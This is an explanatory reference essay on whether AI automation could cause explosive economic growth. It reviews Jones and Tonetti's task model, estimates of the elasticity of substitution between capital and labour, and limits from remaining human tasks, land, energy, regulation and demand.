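In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set out to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the working paper in November 2026. The numbers changed between drafts, and the detailed results below are from the March draft.

No government agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed 100 to 150 tasks essential to each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and then estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

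They combined this figure with official data on output, capital and labour. In their model,

TFP growth = gains common to all tasks + capital's share × (how much faster machines improve than people).

TFP grew by 1.2% a year over the period. Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 2.4% a year (1.7% / 0.7), which leaves about -0.1% for gains common to all tasks. Nearly all TFP growth must therefore have come from machines, whose productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

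Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%. Further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing to output. By this calculation, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later TFP growth.

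The result depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, based mainly on estimates from past data on capital and labour. With σ at 0.1, the freeze removes 57% of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, the baseline in their January slides, it removes 134%, so productivity would have fallen. In every case, automation accounts for more than half of growth.

The ChatGPT estimates matter more. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the March draft gives no figure for the effect of a freeze. The gap could still be large, but the data would no longer show it. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The task lists also leave out work that didn't exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks,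 which is reasonable for driving a tractor but less obviously so for repairing computers.

Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen, so the fall is evidence that computing has complements.

### Infinitely productive machines

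The task model gives a formula for the most that automating part of the economy can add. Divide all tasks into those that machines are about to take over, with output N, and the remaining ones, with output R. The CES formula is then

Y^ρ = a × N^ρ + b × R^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where a and b are constants. In competitive markets, the first term makes up a share s of the total and the second a share 1 − s, where s is the fraction of spending that goes to the first group today.

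Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at the first group of tasks. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, so N^ρ falls to zero as N goes to infinity. Only the second term is left, and it equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the new level of output, which is higher than the old one by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. Labour earns about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work's share of income, s, is one third.

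| σ | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% |

These gains happen once, so even a 50% gain spread over ten years would add only about four percentage points to annual growth.

The latest version seems to use the top row. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who replied to Jones in July, gives the elasticity as 0.2. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's journal article, replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, raises output by 19%. This also implies a σ of 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes another result from the working paper: if productivity fell tenfold in tasks worth 1% of GDP, output would immediately fall by 68%. That fits a σ of 0.2 as well, since at 0.3 the loss would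 be 39%.

A 68% loss may be plausible for the first few hours. Neely mentions an airline whose system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews did the work by hand. But the crews did find a substitute, and firms with years to adjust can find more by redesigning products and processes to need less of whatever is scarce. σ should therefore be higher over longer periods, and a projection for 2060 should use a long-run value. The table shows how much a higher σ would change the result.

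### What the freed workers do

The formula also keeps the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people who did cognitive work would contribute nothing once machines took over all of it. In the example with goods and care, free goods would double output because the fifty workers who made goods could all move into care, but the formula implies that output would stay the same.

Jones and Tonetti offer the formula as a warm-up exercise, and their full model includes the movement of workers between tasks. But the small gains in the table are easy to quote as forecasts. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, adds this movement to the formula.

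Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then become infinitely productive at everything except a share 1 − s of it. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produce that many times as much. Multiplying this by the earlier gain gives

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

If people are left with 5% of the work, the difference is enormous.

| σ | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the last 5% |
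|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No change | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the case in the first row of the table, where no task can replace any other. That is a cautious assumption about σ, because with a higher σ the economy can use plentiful machine work in place of some scarce human work, and output rises further.

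Binder is less cautious in defining the last 5% of tasks. His 20-fold growth requires them to employ only a twentieth of today's workers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do only 19% of all tasks. If the last 5% means 5% of all tasks, those tasks already employ about a quarter of workers, and moving everyone else into them multiplies their workforce by only 3.8. Output then rises about 8.5-fold with σ at 0.3.

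Even an 8.5-fold increase in output leaves room for eight years of explosive growth at 30% a year, and a 72-fold increase leaves room for 16. An economy doubling every month would grow that much in three to six months, so the last few unautomated tasks are a much more serious obstacle to Hanson's doubling times than to 30% growth.

Moving workers also raises the gain from automating cognitive work alone. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48% if everyone who did such work switched to physical tasks, but by only 19% if they stayed idle. If they switched and the amount of equipment in the rest of the economy also doubled, output would rise by 138%.

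All this assumes that people can do the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. An accountant can't learn to rewire a building in a week, and may never be good at teaching young children. People who change jobs would also need tools and workplaces, and some would have to move or get a licence.

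Even if only a tenth of the freed workers could do the last 5% of tasks, output would rise about tenfold with σ at 0.3. How fast people can be trained is a bigger problem. Once machine work is abundant, output can grow only as fast as the effective number of people doing the last tasks. An economy that doubled every year would have to double that number every year, but training an electrician takes several years. AI could guide beginners through some of the work, which would probably help more with wiring than with kindergarten work.

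Growth also depends on which tasks are automated last. Binder accepts Baumol's cost disease, so he expects human services to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. But he argues that the need for human babysitters and singers can't slow the production of steel and robots. He is right about physical output, though GDP could grow much more slowly if people spent most of their money on such services. An unautomated step in making chips or repairing power lines would limit both physical output and GDP.

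Once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at them, a rate that Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti project growth by assuming that automation continues and feeds back into research. New ideas improve machines more than people, so machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run two simulations. In one, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

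| | Automation as in the past | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Each simulation has three alternative endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first simulation, growth speeds up under all three endings, with no visible difference between them for 75 years. Much later, growth explodes under one ending and falls to a low rate under another.

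The slow simulation is less pessimistic than it looks. In the version where the human share shrinks towards zero, growth is heading for 19% a year. It gets there extremely slowly because the feedback is just below the strength needed for an explosion. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, that strength is

(0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output.

With x at 1.7% and output growing by 3% a year, the result is about 1, the threshold for explosive growth. In the computer industry, x is about 4%, so the result is about 2. If ChatGPT's estimate for private business is twice the true rate, the result would be below 0.6, and growth would not accelerate in this way.

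The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace at the start, around 2020, and income becomes infinite about 40 years later. A later start would delay the explosion. Revisions between drafts have raised this simulation's growth rates. In slides for a talk in May, Jones gave rates of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0% at successive points, up from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% in March. The slow simulation hardly changed.

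Jones and Tonetti describe the two simulations as extremes. The second is fast by historical standards, but machines in the computer industry took over only about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over tasks several times faster, and no one can tell from the past whether general-purpose AI could do that.

### How soon the last tasks could fall

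Coey (2026) replied to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but firms would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also lumps AI research together with all other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. And data from the past 40 years or more give little weight to what AI has learned to do in the last three to five.

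The point about directed research seems the most damaging. As a task becomes scarcer, its price rises, and so does the reward for automating it. When electricians are the last expensive part of building a factory, a machine that can do wiring becomes very valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, high wages can make machines worthwhile, but inventors can't concentrate on the most expensive tasks. But strong incentives don't guarantee success, and the last tasks may remain because they are hard to automate.

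Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that people can produce by investing in AI. This changes less than it appears to, because machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task in the model, so a digital worker is just a highly productive machine. Its effect depends on how soon it can do the remaining tasks. His suggestion that people and AI might do the hardest tasks together changes more, because human work would then improve too. If AI tools made people 3% better each year at tasks that always needed a person, long-run growth in output per person would be 3% instead of 0.5%.

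Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects robots to become capable of general-purpose work around 2030 and take over the human tasks that matter for growth. Weak links such as energy would remain, but a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth, which the post expects to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. This forecast depends on progress in cognitive work carrying over to physical work. As evidence, the post offers some demonstrations of robot dexterity and a general trend in AI benchmarks. Building the robots would also take time. Even the more optimistic production scenario described earlier has factories making only 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

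Other theoretical work suggests that the last tasks will be automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn each task from data the economy generates as it operates, where data from one task can help with others. Even when automation eventually becomes complete, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. If that power were −1, for example, and people still did 10% of tasks after ten years, reaching 5% would take another ten years and reaching 2.5% another twenty. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks were automated each year, each halving would take equally long. Growth in the model still becomes explosive once investors can build more capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

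Charles Jones (2026) doesn't rule out a large acceleration. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal article, he writes that annual growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (According to the article's disclosure, he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, an arrangement that came about after he finished writing the article.) His example of a slow transformation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

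## What past data on capital and labour can show about machines that replace workers

Jones and Tonetti based their σ of 0.3 mainly on estimates of how readily capital has replaced labour in the past, most of which are below one. Other economists accept those estimates but doubt that they apply to machines that need no operator.

### Shares, prices and factories

If technology doesn't favour either input, σ determines how income divides between them when prices change:

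capital income / wages = constant × (w / r)^(σ−1),

where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to r. With σ at 0.5, firms use about 5% more capital per worker, so capital income falls by about 5% relative to wages. With σ at 1.5, they use 15% more, and capital income rises by about 5% relative to wages.

Thomas Piketty based his estimate of σ on income shares over the long run. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If σ were below one, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that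 the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at 1.25 by comparing countries in which the relative price of capital goods had changed at different rates. Oberfield and Raval point out that neither this estimate nor Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6 allows for technical change that favours one input.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval start from individual factories. A factory's σ can differ greatly from the economy's. In 1955, Hendrik Houthakker showed that factories with fixed proportions of workers and machines can add up to an economy with σ equal to one, because price changes alter which factories operate. Also, when wages rise, goods from labour-intensive factories become more expensive, so customers buy more from other factories. Oberfield and Raval therefore calculate an industry's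 σ as a weighted average of substitution inside factories and substitution by customers. If those two elasticities are 0.5 and 3, for example, and customers' substitution has a weight of 10%, the industry's σ is 0.75. The weight on customers' substitution is larger when factories differ more in how much capital they use.

| Source | Evidence | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Piketty | Long-run capital stocks and income shares | 1.3–1.6 |
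| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Capital prices across countries | 1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing plants | 0.5–0.7 |

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but less precise studies tended to report larger values, which is a sign of publication bias. Researchers may well discard a negative estimate, because a negative σ makes no economic sense, but they may publish an equally noisy estimate of 2. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to about 0.5.

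It falls further, to 0.3, once they also adjust for two choices of method that tend to raise the estimate. Some studies compare countries, and some look only at how firms' demand for labour responds to wages, ignoring how their demand for capital responds to its cost. The estimate of 1.25 comes from a comparison of countries, which is a reason to discount it. The figure of 0.3 is less secure than the finding that σ is below one, because it depends on a judgement about which methods are best. Michael Knoblach and two colleagues separately reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States and arrived at a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

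Trammell gives two further reasons to think that labour has been a bottleneck that don't require estimating σ. The first is that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. The second is that growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady. If capital could already replace labour easily, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently.

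### Substitution or technical change

The low estimates still depend on an assumption about technology. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that US private firms increased capital relative to labour by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages rose 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology had improved both inputs equally, σ would be 1.7 / 0.9, or about 1.9.

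But technology may have improved them at different rates. The general relationship is

growth of capital per worker = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × (growth of labour's productivity − growth of capital's productivity).

Nobody observes the two productivities separately, so many combinations of them fit the data. The table applies this formula to Young's figures, together with total factor productivity growth of 0.58% a year, and every row fits these averages equally well.

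| Assumed σ | Growth of capital's productivity | Growth of labour's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | −2.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1.9 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that, without further assumptions, no amount of data on quantities and prices is enough to determine both σ and the bias of technical change. Researchers often assume that the bias follows a smooth trend. Young instead uses year-to-year variation across 61 industries and assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated to each other, an assumption he calls "heroic". His preferred estimate of σ is about 0.5, and models with σ above one fit his data less well.

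This estimate implies that capital became less productive every year, which seems absurd when computers were improving rapidly. Jones and Tonetti find the same for private business since 1950, with a decline of 1.0% a year. In the task model, firms that automate more tasks spread their capital over more of them, and with σ below one this looks like falling productivity even if every machine is getting better. So the low estimates make sense only if automation was continuing.

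Estimates from yearly changes may understate long-run substitution, because a factory can't do much about rising wages once its machines are installed. When it replaces them, it can choose a different design, and engineers can develop designs that need fewer people. The difference may be small, since Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick used only slow-moving changes in prices and still found a σ of about 0.4. But their data cover only the kinds of machine that existed at the time. Feder (2026) estimates that innovation made σ vary considerably over time and between countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which would make it a mistake to treat σ as a constant.

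### Two arguments about AI

Sceptics of explosive growth can use the estimates in the following argument.

1. If technology stands still, investment alone can keep output growing only if σ between capital and labour is above one.
2. In past data σ is below one, although firms were replacing workers with machines throughout the period.
3. AI systems and robots will combine with human labour much as earlier machines did.
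4. Investment in them will therefore run into diminishing returns, because people will remain scarce.

Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that economists rejected Piketty's theory of rising inequality for a similar reason. As societies accumulated capital, its returns fell fast enough to keep its share of income from rising sharply.

The opposing argument accepts the estimates.

1. Past capital needed people to operate it, or left other essential work to people.
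2. Machines that could do all human work could operate the other machines as well.
3. Investors could then expand the supply of equipment and of operators together.
4. A shortage of people would therefore no longer cause diminishing returns, whatever σ was in the past.

Trammell holds this view. He thinks capital and labour have always been complements and that full automation would make them substitutes.

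The two arguments conflict only over the sceptics' third premise. That premise is false if machines can do everything, but the opposing argument does not apply if some essential work always needs people. We can't tell from estimates of σ which of these will happen.

Sceptics can reply that "tools that needed operators" is a poor description of the past. Lifts now run without lift operators, and one combine harvester does the work of dozens of farm workers. Such machines replaced all or nearly all of their operators, yet σ for the whole economy stayed below one because people moved to work that machines couldn't do. This is a good reason to doubt that automating many jobs will be enough, but a weaker reason to doubt the effects of a general-purpose machine, which could also do the jobs that displaced workers move to.

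The past estimates would still matter after full automation, because machine workers need equipment too. The earlier calculation based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures showed that a σ of 0.5 between workers and equipment would make very short doubling times less likely, even if machines could do every job.

### How automation changes the measured σ

In the task model, capital and labour substitute for each other more easily than tasks do, because firms also give machines more tasks when wages rise. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour include this response, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ, the elasticity between tasks.

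Suppose machines do half of all tasks, each automated task needs about the same amount of machinery, and each remaining one needs about the same amount of labour. If β is the automated share, then

capital per worker = constant × β / (1 − β) × (w / r)^σ.

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the effect depends on how many tasks firms automate in response.

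| Automated share after the wage rise | Increase in capital per worker | σ an economist would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| 51% | 7.1% | 0.7 |
| 52% | 11.5% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 54% | 4.6 |

Tasks are equally poor substitutes for each other in every row of the table. The measured σ rises above one once firms automate 2% of tasks. It would be far higher if AI could already do 10% of tasks for slightly more than the cost of a person, because a small change in relative costs would then move all of those tasks to machines.

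The measured σ therefore depends on how many tasks are close to the point where machines become worthwhile. Past estimates come from a period when few tasks were that close. They can't show how many tasks will be that close in 2030, because that depends on what AI can do and how much it costs. Once firms had automated all the tasks within reach, the measured σ would fall back towards 0.3 unless further progress made more tasks worth automating. An economy could substitute machines for people easily for a while and still end up short of people.

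### Whether capital is one thing

A more basic objection applies to both sides. K is supposed to be a quantity, but it combines warehouses, lorries and computer chips, which statisticians can add up only using their prices. Those prices depend on wages and interest rates, which economists use the production function to explain. Joan Robinson raised this objection in 1953 and called the aggregate production function a "powerful instrument of miseducation". The dispute that followed became known as the Cambridge capital controversy, because her allies were mostly in Cambridge, England, and her opponents in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

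Paul Samuelson, on the American side, gave an example of the problem in 1966. One method of making a product needs seven workers two years before it is finished. Another needs two workers three years before and six workers one year before. If firms must pay interest on wages until they sell the product, the first method is cheaper at an interest rate of 20%, the second at 80%, and the first again at 120%. Neither method can therefore be called more capital-intensive. In a standard production function, by contrast, a lower interest rate always leads firms to choose more capital per worker.

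Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, conclude that the English side was right that an aggregate capital stock does not always exist, but failed to change standard practice. The critics had no practical replacement, and nearly all standard macroeconomic models still use an aggregate capital stock. Baqaee and Farhi instead derive the economy's elasticities from those of individual producers and from what the producers buy from each other. In their framework, σ depends on how production is organised, so it can change when that organisation changes.

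An estimate of σ for "capital" is thus an average over many kinds of capital, including buildings that can't replace anyone, and a new kind of machine could have a very different σ. This objection applies equally to projections of explosive growth that combine robots, factories and power stations into a single K. It applies less to Binder's calculation with 398 industries, which tracks each industry's equipment separately.

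### Separate estimates for software and AI

Some researchers have therefore split capital into types. Aum and Shin used data on Korean firms and establishments and found a σ of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, found a similar split in nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. Information technology and intellectual property together substituted for labour, while traditional capital complemented it. These results weaken the sceptics' third premise because they suggest that one kind of capital already substitutes for labour.

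Computing's share of American business income has fallen since 2000, which suggests the opposite. The two findings may be compatible, because the falling share is for hardware. Jerbashian also finds that information technology and intellectual property complement each other, so cheap computers could make software more valuable even as hardware earns less income.

The most direct estimate for AI comes from *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026), by Luduvice and Pinheiro, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They built a price index for AI chips that adjusts for speed, memory and power use. The adjusted price fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. By their measure, the US stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They then fitted a production function with separate terms for AI, other equipment, buildings, and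 high- and low-skilled workers.

They estimated an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and a bundle of high-skilled labour and equipment, which makes AI a mild complement. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by only about 1%, partly because AI still has a small weight in production. The estimate suggests that AI had not yet begun to replace skilled workers on a large scale. But 0.89 is close to one, and the AI data series is short and ends in 2024, before AI agents could do much work unaided. The series also measures AI by chips, although better software lets the same chip do far more work.

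Studies of AI's effect on employment have mixed results. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite a study in which firms that adopted AI tended to increase total employment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50% on online job platforms, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. These figures are not elasticities, which also depend on how much cheaper the AI became. They do show that AI can replace people in particular tasks, but the task model already assumes this.

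Many models assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. In the model in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026), the same fall in AI prices weakens demand for formal workers if the elasticity is high and expands formal employment if it is low. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) finds that AI lowers wages only if the elasticity exceeds a threshold he considers empirically implausible. That judgement relies on past estimates, so it assumes they apply to AI, which is the question in dispute.

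### What a higher σ would look like

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the income that goes to AI capital alongside the cost of using it. These data could be used to test whether σ is above one. If it is, the share formula implies that AI's income should rise relative to wages as AI gets cheaper. The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in the cost of AI relative to wages, which would take about seven years at the rate Luduvice and Pinheiro measured.

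| σ between AI and labour | AI income relative to wages |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 68% |
| 0.89 | Falls by 22% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.6 | Quadruples |

AI appears to have passed this test already. Yango cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and a co-author that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the price of AI output fell by almost 90% a year while spending more than doubled, which gives a σ of about 1.4.

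That calculation is far too simple, because spending on any successful new technology rises while firms are adopting it, whatever σ is. Computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s, from 3.7% to 4.3%, before its long fall. Much AI spending is also investment by a few companies in future models. Bontadini and colleagues warn that these companies can dominate the totals, so the test has to use data from the industries that use AI.

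National accounts make it difficult to measure how well AI can replace workers. When a hospital rents AI through a cloud subscription, statisticians usually record the purchase of a service, and the income appears as profit in the software industry. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI's quality. Firms need time to reorganise their work around AI, so early data may understate how well it can eventually replace people.

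The evidence would be more convincing if AI's share of income kept rising across these industries after most firms had adopted it, while its price kept falling. In the economy as a whole, capital per worker would rise quickly without the return on capital falling much, and labour's share of income would shrink. Faster automation could produce the same pattern without any change in σ between tasks, but it would have the same effect on growth for as long as it lasted.

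Even then, a high σ measured today would not guarantee easy substitution later. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a forum post, makes this point about remote work, meaning jobs done entirely on a computer. Firms may find it easy to use somewhat more remote work and somewhat less of everything else at today's proportions, but that doesn't show substitution would still be easy with a thousand times as much remote work and the same number of electricians.

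## Land, energy, regulation and demand

Even if machines could do every task, including electricians' work, they would still need land, energy, government permission and demand for what they made.

### Inputs that machines can't make

Trammell and Korinek let land stand for everything in fixed supply and, in their example, give it 5% of income. If machines do all the work and the quantity of land is set to 1, the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes

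Y = A × K^0.95.

Doubling the machines then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. The drag is mild because the Cobb-Douglas form assumes that machines can make up for scarce land fairly well, for instance by building upwards. If land and machines are complements, with a σ of 0.5, the same 5% land share caps output at 20 times its starting level. The table compares the two cases for an economy that begins by doubling every year, with fixed technology and machines that don't wear out.

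| Machines, compared with the start | Output with σ = 1 | Growth rate with σ = 1 | Output with σ = 0.5 | Growth rate with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 1 | 69% |
| 10 times | 8.9 | 62% | 6.9 | 33% |
| 100 times | 79 | 55% | 16.8 | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 708 | 49% | 19.6 | 0.03% |

So land slows growth slightly in one case and stops it in the other, although its share of income is the same at the start. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, partly because natural resources' share of income is not rising appreciably. Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, which leaves room for six doublings even if nobody learned to use land better, though people would want to keep much of the rest as farmland and forest.

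The Foundation for American Innovation essay quotes a blunter objection, that nobody could inflate today's economy "with a bike pump" to 30 times its size, because the resources it uses would run out. A commenter on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* replies that raw materials have never held back growth before, and that faster growth would bring more machines to extract them. The reply is reasonable, but past economies had decades to find substitutes for whatever ran short, while an economy doubling every year would be about 30 times larger in five years.

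### Energy and waste heat

Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu put the ratio at roughly 1,000 in one passage and 10,000 in another. At these ratios, energy use could double between 10 and 13 times before it matched the supply from sunlight.

Other limits are lower. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and heat from nuclear fission or fusion adds to the heat from the Sun, a point that Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* takes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Solar panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, so their main limit is area. The table starts from Trammell and Korinek's figure and assumes that energy use grows in step with output.

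| Ceiling | Energy use, compared with today | Doublings | Time if output doubles every 20 years | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear heat equal to 1% of sunlight (about 0.7°C of warming) | 50 times | 5.6 | 113 years | 5.6 years |
| Solar panels on all land, 20% efficient | 290 times | 8.2 | 164 years | 8.2 years |
| Nuclear heat equal to 10% of sunlight (about 7°C) | 500 times | 9.0 | 179 years | 9 years |
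| All sunlight reaching the surface | 5,000 times | 12.3 | 246 years | 12.3 years |

(The temperatures follow from the rule that a body's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates. They leave out feedback from clouds and ice.)

None of these ceilings rules out explosive growth. At 30% a year, output would take 15 years to reach the lowest and 32 to reach the highest. If output doubled every month, it would reach all of them within 13 months, so an economy growing at Hanson's pace would soon have to use energy far more efficiently, leave the planet or slow down.

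Naudé (2026) argues in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that industrial growth began the final phase of human existence, and that it will meet a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence. The 26-year figure implies fast growth, so it doesn't support scepticism about such growth. In his account the world economy doubles roughly every 35 years, so 400 years is about 11 doublings, and fitting those into 26 years would take growth of about 34% a year.

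### What a ban would have to cover

Laws could stop growth that is physically possible. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways: restricting large training runs, barring AI from certain work unless people supervise it, and using copyright law to deny developers training data.

Rules requiring courts and hospitals to keep human staff would slow GDP growth, but factories could still build more factories. Preventing an industrial explosion would mean restricting the AI systems themselves, or the robots and the plants that make them.

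Training runs are easier to regulate for now because they need enormous data centres. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a system that takes a giant data centre to train today would need 180 to 10,000 times less computing in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the computing threshold for oversight and monitor more and more computers.

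The number of countries that must agree also grows. At first, agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips or host the largest data centres might be enough. Once the technology had spread, Binder argues, nearly every country would have to refuse it, because few places are unsuitable for an automated economy and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer than the rest. Suppose one country with 1% of world output allowed it and doubled its economy every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. Its output would match that of all the others combined in about seven years. A country with 0.1% would need a little over ten years.

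Other governments could refuse to sell the country chips and machine tools, or threaten it with force, and the slow first doubling would give them time to do so. Binder counters that the temptation to grow faster would never fade, and that a two-year lead means four times the production, including weapons. Forethought's summary of its interview with him describes low-growth restraint as unstable for the same reason.

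Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from rivals who wanted it, so the example is weak evidence about a ban that most governments support. Strict rules have, for instance, held back nuclear power in many countries. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, since it could bring military advantage as well as wealth.

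Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, also expects some jurisdiction to let the machines operate freely eventually, but finds it entirely plausible that coordinated regulation and slow adoption could hold back growth for two or three decades. Regulation therefore seems much more likely to delay fast growth than to prevent it permanently.

### Who would want the output

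Some customers will want a person even when a machine does the job better. Computers have long played chess better than any human, but people still pay to watch humans play. To estimate how far such tastes could limit output, Erdil and Besiroglu use the formula for tasks that machines can't do and assume that everyone moves into the human-only work.

If customers insist on human workers for 10% of what they now buy, and σ between goods is 0.7, output can still rise about 2,000-fold. In their most pessimistic case, where that share is 25% and σ is one third, output rises eightfold. They write that this would be enough for explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade, but at 30% a year an eightfold rise takes just under eight years. Lowering σ to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, reduces the rise in the 10% case from about 2,000-fold to 27-fold.

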